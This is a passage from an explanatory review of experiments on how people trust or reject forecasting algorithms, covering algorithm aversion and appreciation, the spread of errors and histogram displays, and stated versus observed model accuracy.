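People who had seen both their own results and the model's estimated their own average error almost perfectly but overestimated the model's by about half. People who had seen neither estimated the model's error more accurately. Showing people both averages after the practice round could have corrected the mistake, as showing error totals seems to have done at Fort Sill.

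A summary might not have changed every choice, however. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts still believed, on average, that the model's errors were smaller than their own, yet most of them chose their own forecasts. The same mismatch appeared in Study 1. The model came within five percentiles of the truth 18% of the time and participants 14% of the time. People who had seen both sets of forecasts estimated these figures at 37% and 32%, so they overestimated both but judged the gap well. They answered after making their paid forecasts, so their answers may not match what they believed when they chose.

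In every condition where the researchers asked, participants rated the model as more likely than the human to make a perfect forecast. This contradicts some earlier writers' suggestion that people choose human forecasters because they want a chance at a perfect forecast and think only a human can give one. Among people in Study 3b who rated the model as more likely to be perfect, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

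### Whether machines lose more confidence for the same mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues propose that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing them make the same mistake. To test this, they asked participants to rate their confidence in each forecaster from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). Participants who had seen both forecasters were less confident in the model than the control group was, averaging 2.63 versus 3.04 in Study 1 and 3.36 versus 3.75 in Study 3b. Their confidence in their own forecasts was close to the control group's, at 2.66 versus 2.70 in Study 1 and 2.90 versus 2.92 in Study 3b. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, lower confidence in the model accounted for part of the effect in all four studies, while changes in confidence in the human did not in any of them.

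The ratings are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out others. Participants saw the two forecasters make different mistakes, and the model's were usually smaller, which makes the loss of confidence in the model more striking. But participants also began with more confidence in the model and expected it to be exactly right about five times as often as it was, so their confidence in it had more room to drop. In Study 3b, the expected number of exact forecasts fell by about half for both the model and the participants themselves. By this measure, people learned as much from their own errors as from the model's, although their stated confidence in themselves barely changed.

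People reserve some of that leniency for themselves. In Study 4, where the human forecaster was a stranger, participants who had watched only the stranger's forecasts had less confidence in the stranger than the control group did (2.79 compared with 3.11). In Study 2, participants who were paid for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth were more confident in their own forecasts than those paid under stricter rules (3.20 compared with 2.67), and they chose the model less often. Their confidence in the model was about the same, even though the looser rule made both their forecasts and the model's more likely to count as successes.

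Confidence does not fully explain the choices either. Most people who were equally confident in both forecasters bet on the human. Among people who were less confident in the model than in the human, those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't.

One reason to forgive a person's error is that they may learn from it. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and the model as better at weighing information consistently. In Study 2, however, participants barely improved at the task. Their average error was 29.1 percentiles over the 15 practice forecasts, with feedback after each one, and 28.6 over the ten that followed.

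Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested reactions to identical mistakes by humans and algorithms. In one of their two studies, participants read about a college that asked either an admissions officer or a program to identify 30 former students who had failed to graduate. Whichever did the job missed 16 of them. When the researchers described human officers as the usual choice, participants judged the program's failure more harshly than the officer's. When they described programs as the usual choice, the bias shrank or disappeared. The 1,199 participants across the two studies only read about invented cases and had no money at stake, but the result suggests that some of the extra penalty falls on whichever option is unfamiliar, and it may weaken as algorithms become the normal way to do a job.

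### Advice labelled as an algorithm's

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. They asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, then let them revise their estimates after seeing advice of 163 pounds. The advice was the average guess of earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. People moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% when they thought it came from people. The difference also appeared in forecasts of songs' chart positions (37% and 21%) and in predictions of romantic attraction (38% and 26%). The researchers call this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 academic researchers predicted the result of the attraction study, on average they expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

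None of these participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake, and the alternative was another adviser rather than their own judgement. Logg and colleagues examined the second difference using the airline task from Study 3a. As in the original control condition, participants saw no forecasts before choosing. Some chose between the model and themselves, and others between the model and another participant.

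| Experiment with the airline task | Had they seen the model err? | Alternative to the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | No | Another participant | 88% |
| Logg and colleagues | No | Themselves | 66% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 3b | No | Themselves | 54% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 3b | Yes, and their own errors too | Themselves | 42% |

Both differences matter. Making people's own judgement the alternative lowered the share choosing the model by 22 percentage points, and seeing the model's errors lowered it by about 12 compared with the control group. But the two middle rows of the table describe nearly the same choice and also differ by 12 points, so the shares from different experiments are not precise enough to show which difference matters more. Study 4 of the original paper tested the missing combination, a choice between the model and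 a stranger after seeing the model err. Seeing the model's forecasts again made people less likely to choose it, so a preference for their own judgement cannot be the whole explanation.

The two groups of researchers also measured reliance differently. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's advice has used it a good deal, but might still keep their own answer if forced to choose. So when people must use either all of the model's forecasts or none of them, a partial preference for their own judgment can look like complete rejection of the model.

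The results conflict much less than the names "aversion" and "appreciation" suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the original control conditions preferred the model or were roughly indifferent. They also note that later writers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed. But seeing errors does not always remove the preference for machines. In a 1999 study by Dijkstra, which Logg and colleagues cite, people still favoured an expert system's advice after seeing it err.

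Expertise can affect how much people rely on advice more than whether the advice is labelled as human or algorithmic. In the researchers' last experiment, national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or an algorithm. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, the professionals forecast less accurately than ordinary participants, who gave it more weight.

### Letting people adjust the forecasts

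If people reject a model because they cannot correct it when it seems wrong, giving them a little control might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested this in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* by asking 288 people to predict the percentiles of 20 high school students on a mathematics test. They told all participants that the model's estimates were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants then chose whether to use the model, under different rules about changing its forecasts.

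| Rule for those who chose the model | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| No changes | 32% |
| Change any forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% |

Participants who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by 4.7 on average, less than half the permitted amount. Those who could make changes forecast more accurately and earned more than those who couldn't, largely because more of them used the model. In a later study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose the model.

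These participants knew the model's average error but had not watched it fail. Another study in the same paper is closer to the 2015 experiments because participants received feedback on their forecasts. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts didn't lose confidence in it after it erred, and they were more willing to use it again. Limited adjustment also led to better forecasts over time than unlimited adjustment. So people may tolerate errors in a model's record if they believe they can reduce future ones.

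Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, predicting hourly bicycle rentals. They preregistered the study and told the 280 participants that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average. Of those who could not change the model's forecasts, 51% chose to use it, compared with 74% of those who could change them by up to 50 bicycles. This gain of 23 percentage points is about half that of the original study, mainly because more people chose the model even when they could not change its forecasts. Charts of how the model weighed the weather and the time of day made little difference. The model was chosen by 64% of participants who saw them and 60% of those who did not.

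Being able to adjust the model's forecasts did not make participants more accurate than the model. Those who could change the forecasts freely had an average error of 100 bicycles, compared with 128 for those who chose whether to use the model but could not adjust its forecasts.

### How well the original effect has held up

Other experiments support the 2015 finding. *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2024) reviewed earlier work and found that, in most studies that gave people feedback on an algorithm's practice performance, people relied on it less after seeing it err. The large meta-analyses of 2025 and 2026 mostly address whether people prefer humans to AI in general.

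Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often arises from the way researchers study it. Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues (2026) found that customers respond somewhat less favourably on average when firms introduce AI agents. *AI aversion or appreciation* (2025), published in *Psychological Bulletin*, offers an account of when each occurs. According to MIT Sloan, its review of more than 160 studies found that people appreciated AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task did not call for a personal approach. A track record could affect how capable people consider the AI to be.

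These averages do not show whether watching errors lowers reliance. Neither does a preregistered experiment in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025). Participants judged answers to economic questions no more harshly when they came from chatbots than from human economists, but they had not seen either source make mistakes beforehand. Antoniou also cites a 2024 study by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which information about an algorithm's performance made people more willing to rely on it, though still less than they should have been. The effect of performance information may depend on whether people read a summary or watch each failure.

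The original experiments also left out models that were no better than the people using them, a case that matters for calibrated trust. Any drop in reliance therefore counted as a mistake. Tse and colleagues gave 288 participants either a good algorithm for forecasting share prices, with an average error of 4.9%, or a bad one, with an average error of 18.4%, and told them their algorithm's average error. Some participants also practised on ten shares and then learned either their own errors or both their own and the algorithm's.

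Without practice, people who could revise their forecasts freely relied on the two algorithms to a similar degree, despite knowing that one was nearly four times as inaccurate. Practice lowered reliance on both. Participants with the good algorithm relied on it about as much as they should have for accuracy. Those with the bad one relied on it too much, even when they could work out that their own forecasts were more accurate, and would have forecast better by ignoring it. Relying less on the algorithm, which cost participants money in the 2015 experiments, was therefore appropriate for this group, but they did not reduce their reliance enough.

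## The spread of errors and the choice of forecaster

Tse and colleagues told their participants an algorithm's average error, but an average doesn't show how the errors are spread. One forecaster may miss by about the same amount every time, while another is often exact and sometimes far off. Berkeley Dietvorst, who led the algorithm aversion experiments, argues in two later papers that people often prefer the erratic forecaster, even when its average error is larger. If he is right, people may reject an accurate algorithm because of how its errors are spread, even if they have no objection to algorithms.

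### Two histograms with similar averages

Suppose two forecasters each predict the number of customers at a café on 100 days. A performance histogram shows the size of the error along the bottom and the number of days with that error as the height of the bar. The steady forecaster is off by 4 customers every day, so its histogram has one bar at 4, with a height of 100 days. The variable forecaster is exactly right on 50 days and off by 10 customers on the other 50, so its histogram has bars at 0 and 10, each with a height of 50 days.

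The steady forecaster is better by the usual measures. Its mean error is 4, against 5 for the variable one. Its mean squared error, which gives large errors more weight by squaring each error before averaging, is 16 against 50. But suppose a user's dissatisfaction with a forecast equals the square root of its error. Dissatisfaction is then √4, or 2, for every steady forecast and averages (0 + √10) / 2, or 1.58, for the variable ones, so this user will prefer the variable forecaster.

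The square root is one example of diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that the first unit of error feels worse than each later one. Increasing the error from 0 to 1 raises its square root by 1.00, from 1 to 2 by 0.41, and from 9 to 10 by only 0.16.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, writes the felt penalty for an error of size *e* as *e*^α. Setting α to 2 gives squared error, and setting it to 1 gives absolute error. Values between 0 and 1 give diminishing sensitivity, and as α approaches 0, all misses count the same, so only exact answers matter. In the café example, the variable forecaster has the lower average penalty when 10^α / 2 is less than 4^α, or when α is below about 0.76, so fairly mild diminishing sensitivity is enough to reverse the ranking. Dietvorst uses the formula for illustration and doesn't claim that people's feelings follow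 it exactly.

### How much worse each unit of error feels

Dietvorst asked about 250 people to imagine predicting how many of a flower's five petals would have spots. They rated how happy they would be, on a nine-point scale, if the prediction were exact, off by one, and so on up to off by five. The average rating fell by 2.3 points between exact and off by one, and by at most 0.95 points for each additional petal of error.

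A similar group rated how a man called Jim would feel after betting on the roll of a die. The first unit of error lowered the rating by 5.25 points, and no later unit lowered it by more than 0.2. This result is weaker evidence, because someone who bets on 1 loses the bet whether they roll a 2 or a 6.

In the flower study, 28% of participants reported only one drop in happiness, as did 51% in the die study. Nearly all of them placed it at the first unit of error, so they seem to have sorted predictions into right and wrong. Most of the others reported several drops.

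Dietvorst offers several possible causes and doesn't try to separate them. A difference of two units is easier to notice between 0 and 2 than between 20 and 22. People may remember past forecasts only roughly, as right, close or wrong. They may also have learned the habit from contests and exams that reward only the best answers.

### Choosing between models

People had no money at stake when they rated imaginary errors, so Dietvorst also ran experiments with bonuses. In three of them, each with about 500 online participants, people saw two models' estimates and the right answer on each of nine or ten trials. They then chose one model for a further trial that determined their bonus. The table describes the records they saw, with mean errors calculated from the published designs.

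| Study | Steadier model | Riskier model | Mean error, steadier and riskier | Chose the riskier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | Off by 1 eight times and by 8 once | Exact eight times and off by 9 once | 1.8 and 1.0 | 87% |
| 3b | Never exact, off by 1 to 7 | Exact six times, off by 3, 7 and 11 | 3.2 and 2.3 | 87% |
| 3c | Always off by 1 | Exact twice, off by 4 four times and by 8 four times | 1.0 and 4.8 | 8% |

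In Studies 3a and 3c, the two models paid the same bonus on average. In Study 3b, the bonus shrank with the square of the error, so the riskier model paid less (roughly $1.01 against $1.07), but people still chose it.

The first two results show that most people don't weigh errors by their squares. They are weaker evidence of diminishing sensitivity, because the riskier model also had the lower mean error in both studies, so someone who disliked every unit of error equally would have picked it too. Someone who only counted how often each model came closer would also have picked it, since it came closer in eight of nine trials in Study 3a and six of nine in Study 3b.

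Study 3c shows a limit to the preference. In that study, 92% of people chose a model that was never perfect over one that sometimes was, so they did not care only about exact answers. Under Dietvorst's formula, people would prefer the sometimes-perfect model only if α were below 0.128.

Study 3d is a better test because both models had the same mean error. Its 501 participants predicted the output of a "number machine", which combined three input numbers and then added or subtracted one at random. In each of 20 practice trials, they saw the inputs, made a prediction, and then saw a model's prediction and the right answer. For half the participants, the model left out the random part, so it was always off by one. For the other half, it included a guess at the random part, so it was exact half the time and off by two otherwise. Participants then chose between their own prediction and the model's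 for a final trial, which paid $1 minus ten cents for each unit of error. Choosing either model would earn 90 cents on average.

When the model was always off by one, 36% chose it over themselves, compared with 51% when it was sometimes exact. Dietvorst found the same preference when people chose between two models. This preference can't come from counting which model was closer more often, because each beats the other half the time.

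Study 3d has another possible explanation. The model was never right in 20 attempts, so participants may have rejected it because they thought it failed to capture how the machine operates, and not because small errors bothered them. In fact, the model captured everything except the part that nobody could predict.

Refusing either model was usually a mistake. In practice, participants' own predictions were off by 1.77 units on average, and only 11 of the 501 participants did better than the model. In the final trial, people's errors were 0.71 units larger than the model's, a difference worth about seven cents.

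### When a chance of being exact is worth the risk

Preferring the variable forecaster is sensible when the actual harm from errors grows with their size in the same way as the felt harm. For example, if a café's owner enters a contest that pays only for predicting the exact number of customers, the owner will win half the time with the variable forecaster and never with the steady one.

Many practical tasks have a tolerance: errors up to a certain size do no harm, and larger ones spoil the result. With a tolerance of 3 customers, the variable forecaster succeeds on half the days and the steady one on none. With a tolerance of 5, the steady forecaster succeeds every day and the variable one still on half. A user who knows the tolerance can read these success rates from the two histograms, but not from the mean errors of 4 and 5.

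Preferring the variable forecaster is a mistake when harm grows in proportion to the error, or faster. If a forecast wastes one meal for every customer it is off by, the variable forecaster wastes 25% more food. If a large error can do lasting harm, as a badly wrong dose of medicine can, the difference between the forecasters is likely to be much larger.

The variable forecaster's chance of beating the steady one falls as the number of forecasts grows. For a single day, it has an even chance of coming closer. Over ten days, its total error is lower 17% of the time, equal 21% and higher 62%. Over 100 days, its chance of a lower total is below 2%. Dietvorst's participants chose a forecaster for one trial, and he suggests that people may weigh errors differently when they set a policy for many predictions. A hospital or shop sets such a policy when it chooses a forecasting system.

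### Why unpredictable tasks favour human judgement

Dietvorst and Bharti's *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (2020) uses diminishing sensitivity to explain when people reject algorithms. It reports nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some of them, people made forecasts under different degrees of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's (Chicago Booth, *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*). The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* describes the contrast between outcomes determined by an equation and random outcomes.

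The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, but its chance of an exact forecast fell as uncertainty rose, as any forecaster's would. Participants became more likely to choose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm was better on average, because they gave more weight to their belief that their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

The square-root scale shows how this can happen. Suppose that on a fully predictable task the algorithm is always exact and a person is always off by 2. The felt errors are 0 and 1.41, so the algorithm is clearly ahead. Now suppose the task involves chance, and the algorithm is off by 9 and the person by 11. The algorithm is still more accurate by two units, but the felt errors are 3.00 and 3.32, and a small wish to decide for oneself could outweigh the difference. If the user also believes that the person is exact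 one time in five and off by 13.75 otherwise, the person's average error is still 11, but the average felt error falls to 2.97. This is below the algorithm's 3.00, so the person is now the more attractive forecaster despite being less accurate on average.

Other experiments in the 2020 paper offered no human forecaster, so a preference for people over machines can't explain the results. People who chose between two models with the same average performance preferred the one more likely to make a perfect or near-perfect forecast, though it was also more likely to make a bad one. In one experiment, people were willing to pay more for an upgrade that improved the odds of a perfect forecast than for upgrades that didn't, although average performance and expected earnings were equal.

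Dietvorst thinks people see humans as the riskier option. He told Chicago Booth that human forecasters are "a little worse on average, but they could do anything". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, a 2023 study, offers some independent support. Each participant answered questions alongside another person or an AI agent and repeatedly judged how well the teammate was doing. People expected the AI to do better than other people on average, and with less variation. Someone who holds those beliefs and has diminishing sensitivity might reasonably use a machine for arithmetic but a person for picking stocks.

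In a Chicago Booth talk, Dietvorst makes a similar contrast between solving basic mathematics problems and forecasting next quarter's sales. An algorithm can solve the problems correctly essentially every time, and people who see that will readily use it. No method can forecast sales correctly every time, because some of what determines them hasn't happened yet. Even an algorithm that uses the best possible strategy will therefore make errors that can't be removed, and Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that better technology alone will not win people over in such areas.

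Anyone who publishes a track record therefore has a strong reason to show what a good result would look like. A histogram with few exact forecasts may make the best available program look poor. Users turn away from the algorithm because they believe people make exact forecasts more often, and a histogram of human forecasts on the same cases, shown beside the program's, would let them check whether that is true.

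### How much algorithm aversion this explains

A preference for how errors are spread can look like a dislike of machines. In Study 3d, changing only the spread of the model's errors cut the share of participants who refused it from 64% to 49%. That is a substantial drop, but about half still refused a model that was sometimes exact and nearly always better than they were, so something besides the spread of errors also kept them from using it.

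The 2015 experiments are harder to explain by the spread of errors alone. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people rated the model as more likely than a human to make a perfect forecast, and the model did make more of them. A user who wanted the best chance of an exact answer should therefore have chosen the model. A rule about the size of errors also can't explain why confidence would fall faster after a machine's mistake than after a person's mistake of the same size.

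Another of Dietvorst's findings may fill part of the gap. In a study that Chicago Booth summarises, participants who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their performance goal stayed with human forecasting, even though they believed the algorithm would outperform them. Dietvorst suggests that people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets a target, when they ought to ask whether it beats the human. People who do this don't necessarily dislike machines, but they hold algorithms to a standard that they don't apply to human forecasters.

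*People underestimate the errors made by algorithms* offers evidence against diminishing sensitivity. This 2021 survey of a representative sample found no sign that people become less sensitive to each additional algorithm error. It also found no detectable relationship between people's attitudes to risk and how many algorithm errors they would accept across three areas of decision-making.

The survey and Dietvorst's experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the survey concerned the number of errors and the experiments mostly concern their size. A decision about whether someone will repay a loan or commit another crime is either right or wrong, with no near misses. Still, the survey suggests that the spread of errors does not fully explain aversion to algorithms, because in some areas, such as the rejection of suitable job applicants, respondents would accept fewer errors from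 an algorithm than from human experts.

### Building models that are right more often

Developers can change the spread of a model's errors as well as how they present it. Many statistical models minimise squared error, which leads them to predict the mean of the possible outcomes. This avoids large misses, but the mean may be an unlikely or even impossible outcome.

To show the problem, Dietvorst told participants how many spotted petals each of the first 35 flowers had. The mean was 3.2, the median 4 and the most common number 5. When 250 people chose among three models that each predicted one of these values, 61% picked 5, 26% picked 4 and 13% picked 3.2. The model that predicted 3.2 minimised squared error, but it could never be exactly right because a flower can't have 3.2 spotted petals.

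In another study, a restaurant reviewer had given either only whole-star ratings or only half-star ratings such as 3.5. Participants could predict any rating from zero to five in half-star steps. About 95% predicted a whole number for the whole-star reviewer, and 86% predicted a half-star rating for the half-star reviewer. They evidently wanted a prediction that could be exactly right, whether or not it was a round number. Dietvorst suggests that sports fans may likewise prefer to hear that a team will win by 3 points rather than by 2.48.

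Rounding a forecast to a possible outcome usually does little harm. Designing a whole model to suit people's preference for exact answers can do more, because the model will sometimes make larger errors. Dietvorst points out that in Study 3d the sometimes-exact model increased use and so increased earnings. But the two models in that study had the same expected bonus, so choosing the sometimes-exact one didn't lower what participants could expect to earn. In Study 3b, where large errors reduced the bonus more, the popular model produced a lower bonus. A developer has to compare what users gain by using the program at all with what they lose from its larger errors.

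### What people have seen in experiments

Few experiments seem to have shown people histograms of human and machine errors. Participants in Studies 3a to 3d saw one forecast at a time and had to form an impression of the errors from memory. In other studies, Dietvorst showed charts of the outcomes to be predicted, but not of any forecaster's performance.

Those charts still provide some evidence of how people read a distribution. Participants saw a graph and a written summary of past outcomes, then predicted the next one. After the chart of flowers, 68% predicted within half a petal of 5 spotted petals. Another chart showed 63 departure times for a flight from Chicago to New York. The most common time was 6:10, but a few long delays raised the mean to about 6:18, and 41% of participants predicted within half a minute of 6:10. In a third study, of 437 star ratings for a phone charger, 63%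 predicted five stars or close to it, although the mean was 3.9.

In the charger study and another about office lunches, people who did better on a short numeracy test were more likely to predict the most common value, so these participants were not simply misreading the charts. Readers of an error histogram would probably also give great weight to the tallest bar, and be strongly drawn to a tall one at zero, but the studies of outcomes don't test this.

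*Algorithmic versus Human Advice* (You, Yang and Li, 2022) provides the nearest comparison of displays. Across five experiments, people generally followed an algorithm's advice more than identical advice from humans. Telling them about the algorithm's prediction errors in aggregated form did not reduce this preference, but a more elaborate presentation did. According to *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), that presentation was a series of numbers instead of an average, so it was a list rather than a histogram.

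You and colleagues think the list probably took too much mental effort, which interfered with taking advice. A list also shows each large miss that an average hides, and people's reaction to those misses could by itself have lowered reliance. A histogram would help separate these explanations because it shows the misses but is easier to read than a list.

It might also weaken any preference that comes from poor memory, because the reader would see every error at once. It probably wouldn't remove the preference altogether, because the people who rated their happiness with imagined flower predictions had nothing to remember and still showed diminishing sensitivity.

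### How a histogram can mislead

A histogram groups errors into ranges called bins, and the width of the bins determines which differences a reader can see. With bins one customer wide, the chart shows that the café's steady forecaster never gets the number exactly right. With bins of 0–4, 5–9 and 10–14, all the steady forecaster's forecasts fall into the first bar, along with the variable forecaster's exact ones, so the steady forecaster looks twice as likely to be accurate. With a single bin from 0 to 10, the two charts are identical. The best bins suit the user's needs, with a boundary at the largest error that does no harm.

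The range of the horizontal axis matters most when errors are large. An axis that stops at 8 leaves out half of the variable forecaster's record, and the remaining bar shows only perfect forecasts. A final bar labelled "8 or more" includes those forecasts but doesn't show whether they missed by 10 customers or by 100.

Starting a bar chart's vertical axis above zero exaggerates small differences. If two programs are exact on 80 and 85 days out of 100 and the axis starts at 75, the second program's bar is twice as tall as the first's. Bars that show counts also mislead when the records differ in length. A program that is exact in 250 of 500 forecasts has a bar ten times as tall as one that is exact in 25 of 50, though both are exact half the time. Percentages make the bars comparable, provided the chart also states the number of forecasts.

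Designers must also decide whether to show the direction of errors. The café histograms show only their size. If the steady forecaster always predicts four customers too many, the owner can subtract four and be exact every day, which makes this forecaster by far the better choice. If its predictions are too high on some days and too low on others, with no pattern, the owner cannot correct for the error. The two cases look the same on a chart of error sizes, but a chart with overestimates to the right of zero and underestimates to the left would distinguish them.

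A short record can mislead whatever axis the chart uses. If twenty forecasts are spread over twenty narrow bins, chance will produce gaps and spikes that a reader may mistake for features of the forecaster. Rare disasters are also likely to be missing. If a program makes a ruinous error once in 50 forecasts on average, a record of 20 forecasts will contain no such error 67% of the time, and even a record of 100 will contain none 13% of the time. After 20 forecasts without a disaster, a user can be 95% sure only that disasters happen in fewer than about one in seven forecasts. The empty right-hand side of the chart, which matters most to a user who could not survive one very large error, has the least evidence behind it, even though it looks reassuring.

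## Stated accuracy against the accuracy users see for themselves

A percentage or chart that comes with a product describes tests that someone else ran. Once people use the product, they see results of their own, which can differ from the stated ones. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, measured how much each affects reliance. A high stated figure made people follow a model more often, but most of this effect disappeared after they saw one summary of the model's results.

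### Predicting second dates

Participants in the online experiments predicted whether people at real speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. In each of 40 cases, they read about the two people, including how one had rated the other's attractiveness, intelligence and other qualities. They made a prediction, then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their own.

The first experiment had 1,994 participants. Some received no information about the model's accuracy. The others read that its predictions had been correct for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of speed daters, and they saw the figure again with every prediction. These figures were true, because the researchers had built four models that reached those accuracies on 500 test cases. All four models made the same predictions in the 40 cases that participants saw, so differences between the groups came from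 the stated figure.

After 20 cases, a results screen showed participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80% for everyone. They never learned which individual answers were right. Yin and colleagues measured trust by the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, although Lee and See would say both measure reliance. At the end, participants also rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half.

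In the first half, people who were told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than the rest. Those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those given no figure. The table gives the effect sizes as eta squared, the share of the variation among participants that the stated figure accounts for.

| Measure | First 20 cases | Last 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 3.6% | 0.7% |
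| Switch fraction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The effects were small at first and shrank by about four-fifths after the results screen, though they remained statistically significant. A ten-cent bonus for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either half.

Whether people were right to discount the stated figure so heavily depends on how much they should have trusted the tests behind it. If someone treats the 500 test cases and the 20 observed ones as a single record, the 90% model has 466 correct answers out of 520 (89.6%) and the 60% model has 316 (60.8%), so the results screen should hardly change their opinion. Someone who suspects that the test cases differ from their own should give the 20 results much more weight. That suspicion would have been correct in this experiment, because the researchers chose cases on which the model scored 80% in both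 halves, whatever figure people had read.

Outside the laboratory, 20 results can easily mislead people about a model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer out of 20 right about 13% of the time. Yin and colleagues warn that people may reject an accurate model after a few unlucky results, and they ask designers to explain how uncertain a short record is.

### When the model does much better or worse than promised

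A second experiment, with 757 participants, used stated accuracies of 60% and 90% and observed accuracies of 55% and 100%. When the model was right every time in the first half, people who had read that it was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60%. When it was right only 55% of the time, the stated accuracy no longer made a detectable difference (*p* > .5 for both measures of reliance).

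In the third experiment, 1,042 participants read that the model was 50% or 90% accurate, then saw it score 55%, 80% or 100% in the first half. Everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. The accuracy they had seen in the first half affected how often they followed those predictions, whichever figure they had read.

The stated accuracy also mattered, this time even after a score of 55%. Yin and colleagues suspect that the difference between 50% and 90% was large enough to detect, while the difference between 60% and 90% was too small. The 50% label may also have had a special effect, since tossing a coin answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time.

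### Comparing the model with oneself

In the first experiment, agreement with the model rose after the results screen in all ten groups, including those told that the model was 90% or 95% accurate and then shown that it had scored only 80%. If people had mainly compared the model's results with its stated accuracy, those groups should have agreed with it less after seeing the results.

People seem instead to have compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten the model in the first half, so nearly everyone saw that it had scored higher than they had. Yin and colleagues looked separately at 176 people whose own accuracy was above the model's stated figure but below its observed 80%. Their average switch fraction rose by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the group, although the increase was statistically significant in only two of the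 four groups. If these people had compared their own accuracy with the stated figure, they would have relied on the model less.

This analysis was exploratory. Because every participant saw the results screen, it is unclear how much of the rise came from the screen and how much from growing used to the model. Contrary to what the comparison would predict, reliance did not clearly increase among people who had read that the model was 90% accurate, saw it score 55% and did even worse themselves. A model that falls 35 points short of its advertised accuracy may lose credibility even with users it outperforms.

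Even after seeing the screen, participants relied on the model less than the scores justified. On average, participants in every group kept their own answer in roughly 40% or more of their disagreements with the model, though almost all had just learned that it was more accurate than they were.

### Reputation in a game of Tetris

In *Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent*, Becker, Spannagl and colleagues (2025) found that advance information affected trust for an even shorter time. Their 253 participants played a cooperative version of Tetris with an artificial agent that had either a good or a bad reputation and played either well or badly. Reputation affected how much people said they trusted the agent before the game. Once play began, the agent's performance determined how often they delegated to it and how much they trusted it afterwards.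 Trust changed most when the reputation and the performance conflicted.

Becker's *An agent's reputation and skill affect self-reported trust differently from behavioral trust* gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. On each turn, participants could choose one of four pieces themselves or let the agent choose, without time pressure. The effect of the agent's skill on later trust also depended on how well participants had played, which again suggests that people judge a machine by comparing its performance with their own.

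Yin and colleagues found that the stated figure still had some influence, while Becker and colleagues found none. The tasks may explain the difference. A Tetris player can see at once whether the agent has placed a piece well, and can try it for a turn with little risk. A participant in the speed-dating task saw only one score, after 20 cases, and was reminded of the stated figure with every case. Sample size also matters, because a comparison of two groups totalling 253 people would, more than half the time, miss an effect as small as the one that remained in the speed-dating task. Becker and colleagues suggest that reputation may have mattered little because people had a new tool they could explore.

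### Trust above and below 70%

If people learn from what they see, their trust in a system should rise when its accuracy is above some level and fall when it is below. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, put that level at about 70%. Thirty participants played quality inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. A simulated monitor turned on a red light when it classified a glass as faulty, and participants decided whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then saw the glass's true condition, won or lost an imaginary $100, and rated their trust in the monitor. Each participant inspected 30 glasses with each of seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

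Participants' trust didn't differ between the monitors after one glass. By the fifth glass, the more accurate a monitor was, the more participants trusted it. Trust rose over time for the more accurate monitors and fell for those less than 70% accurate, and it had settled by about the twenty-fifth glass.

The threshold describes how people felt about these monitors, not the point at which a monitor became useful. Participants could not inspect the glass before deciding, so the light was their only evidence. Following a monitor that was right 60% of the time would have won them money, yet their trust in it declined. With a monitor that was right 30% of the time, they would have been right 70% of the time by doing the opposite of what it indicated. Even in the last five trials, people who thought a monitor was right only 21% to 30% of the time followed it 54% of the time.

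A different task could easily produce a different threshold. Before the main trials, participants practised with a monitor that never erred, which may have raised their expectations, and trust probably depends on whether a system does better or worse than its user expected. An aid's usefulness also depends on how accurate the user is without it and how serious the consequences of an error are. Yu and colleagues caution that their monitor was among the simplest possible decision aids and that researchers should examine other features of real systems before generalising.

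### Explaining 75% with trains, vaccines and weather forecasts

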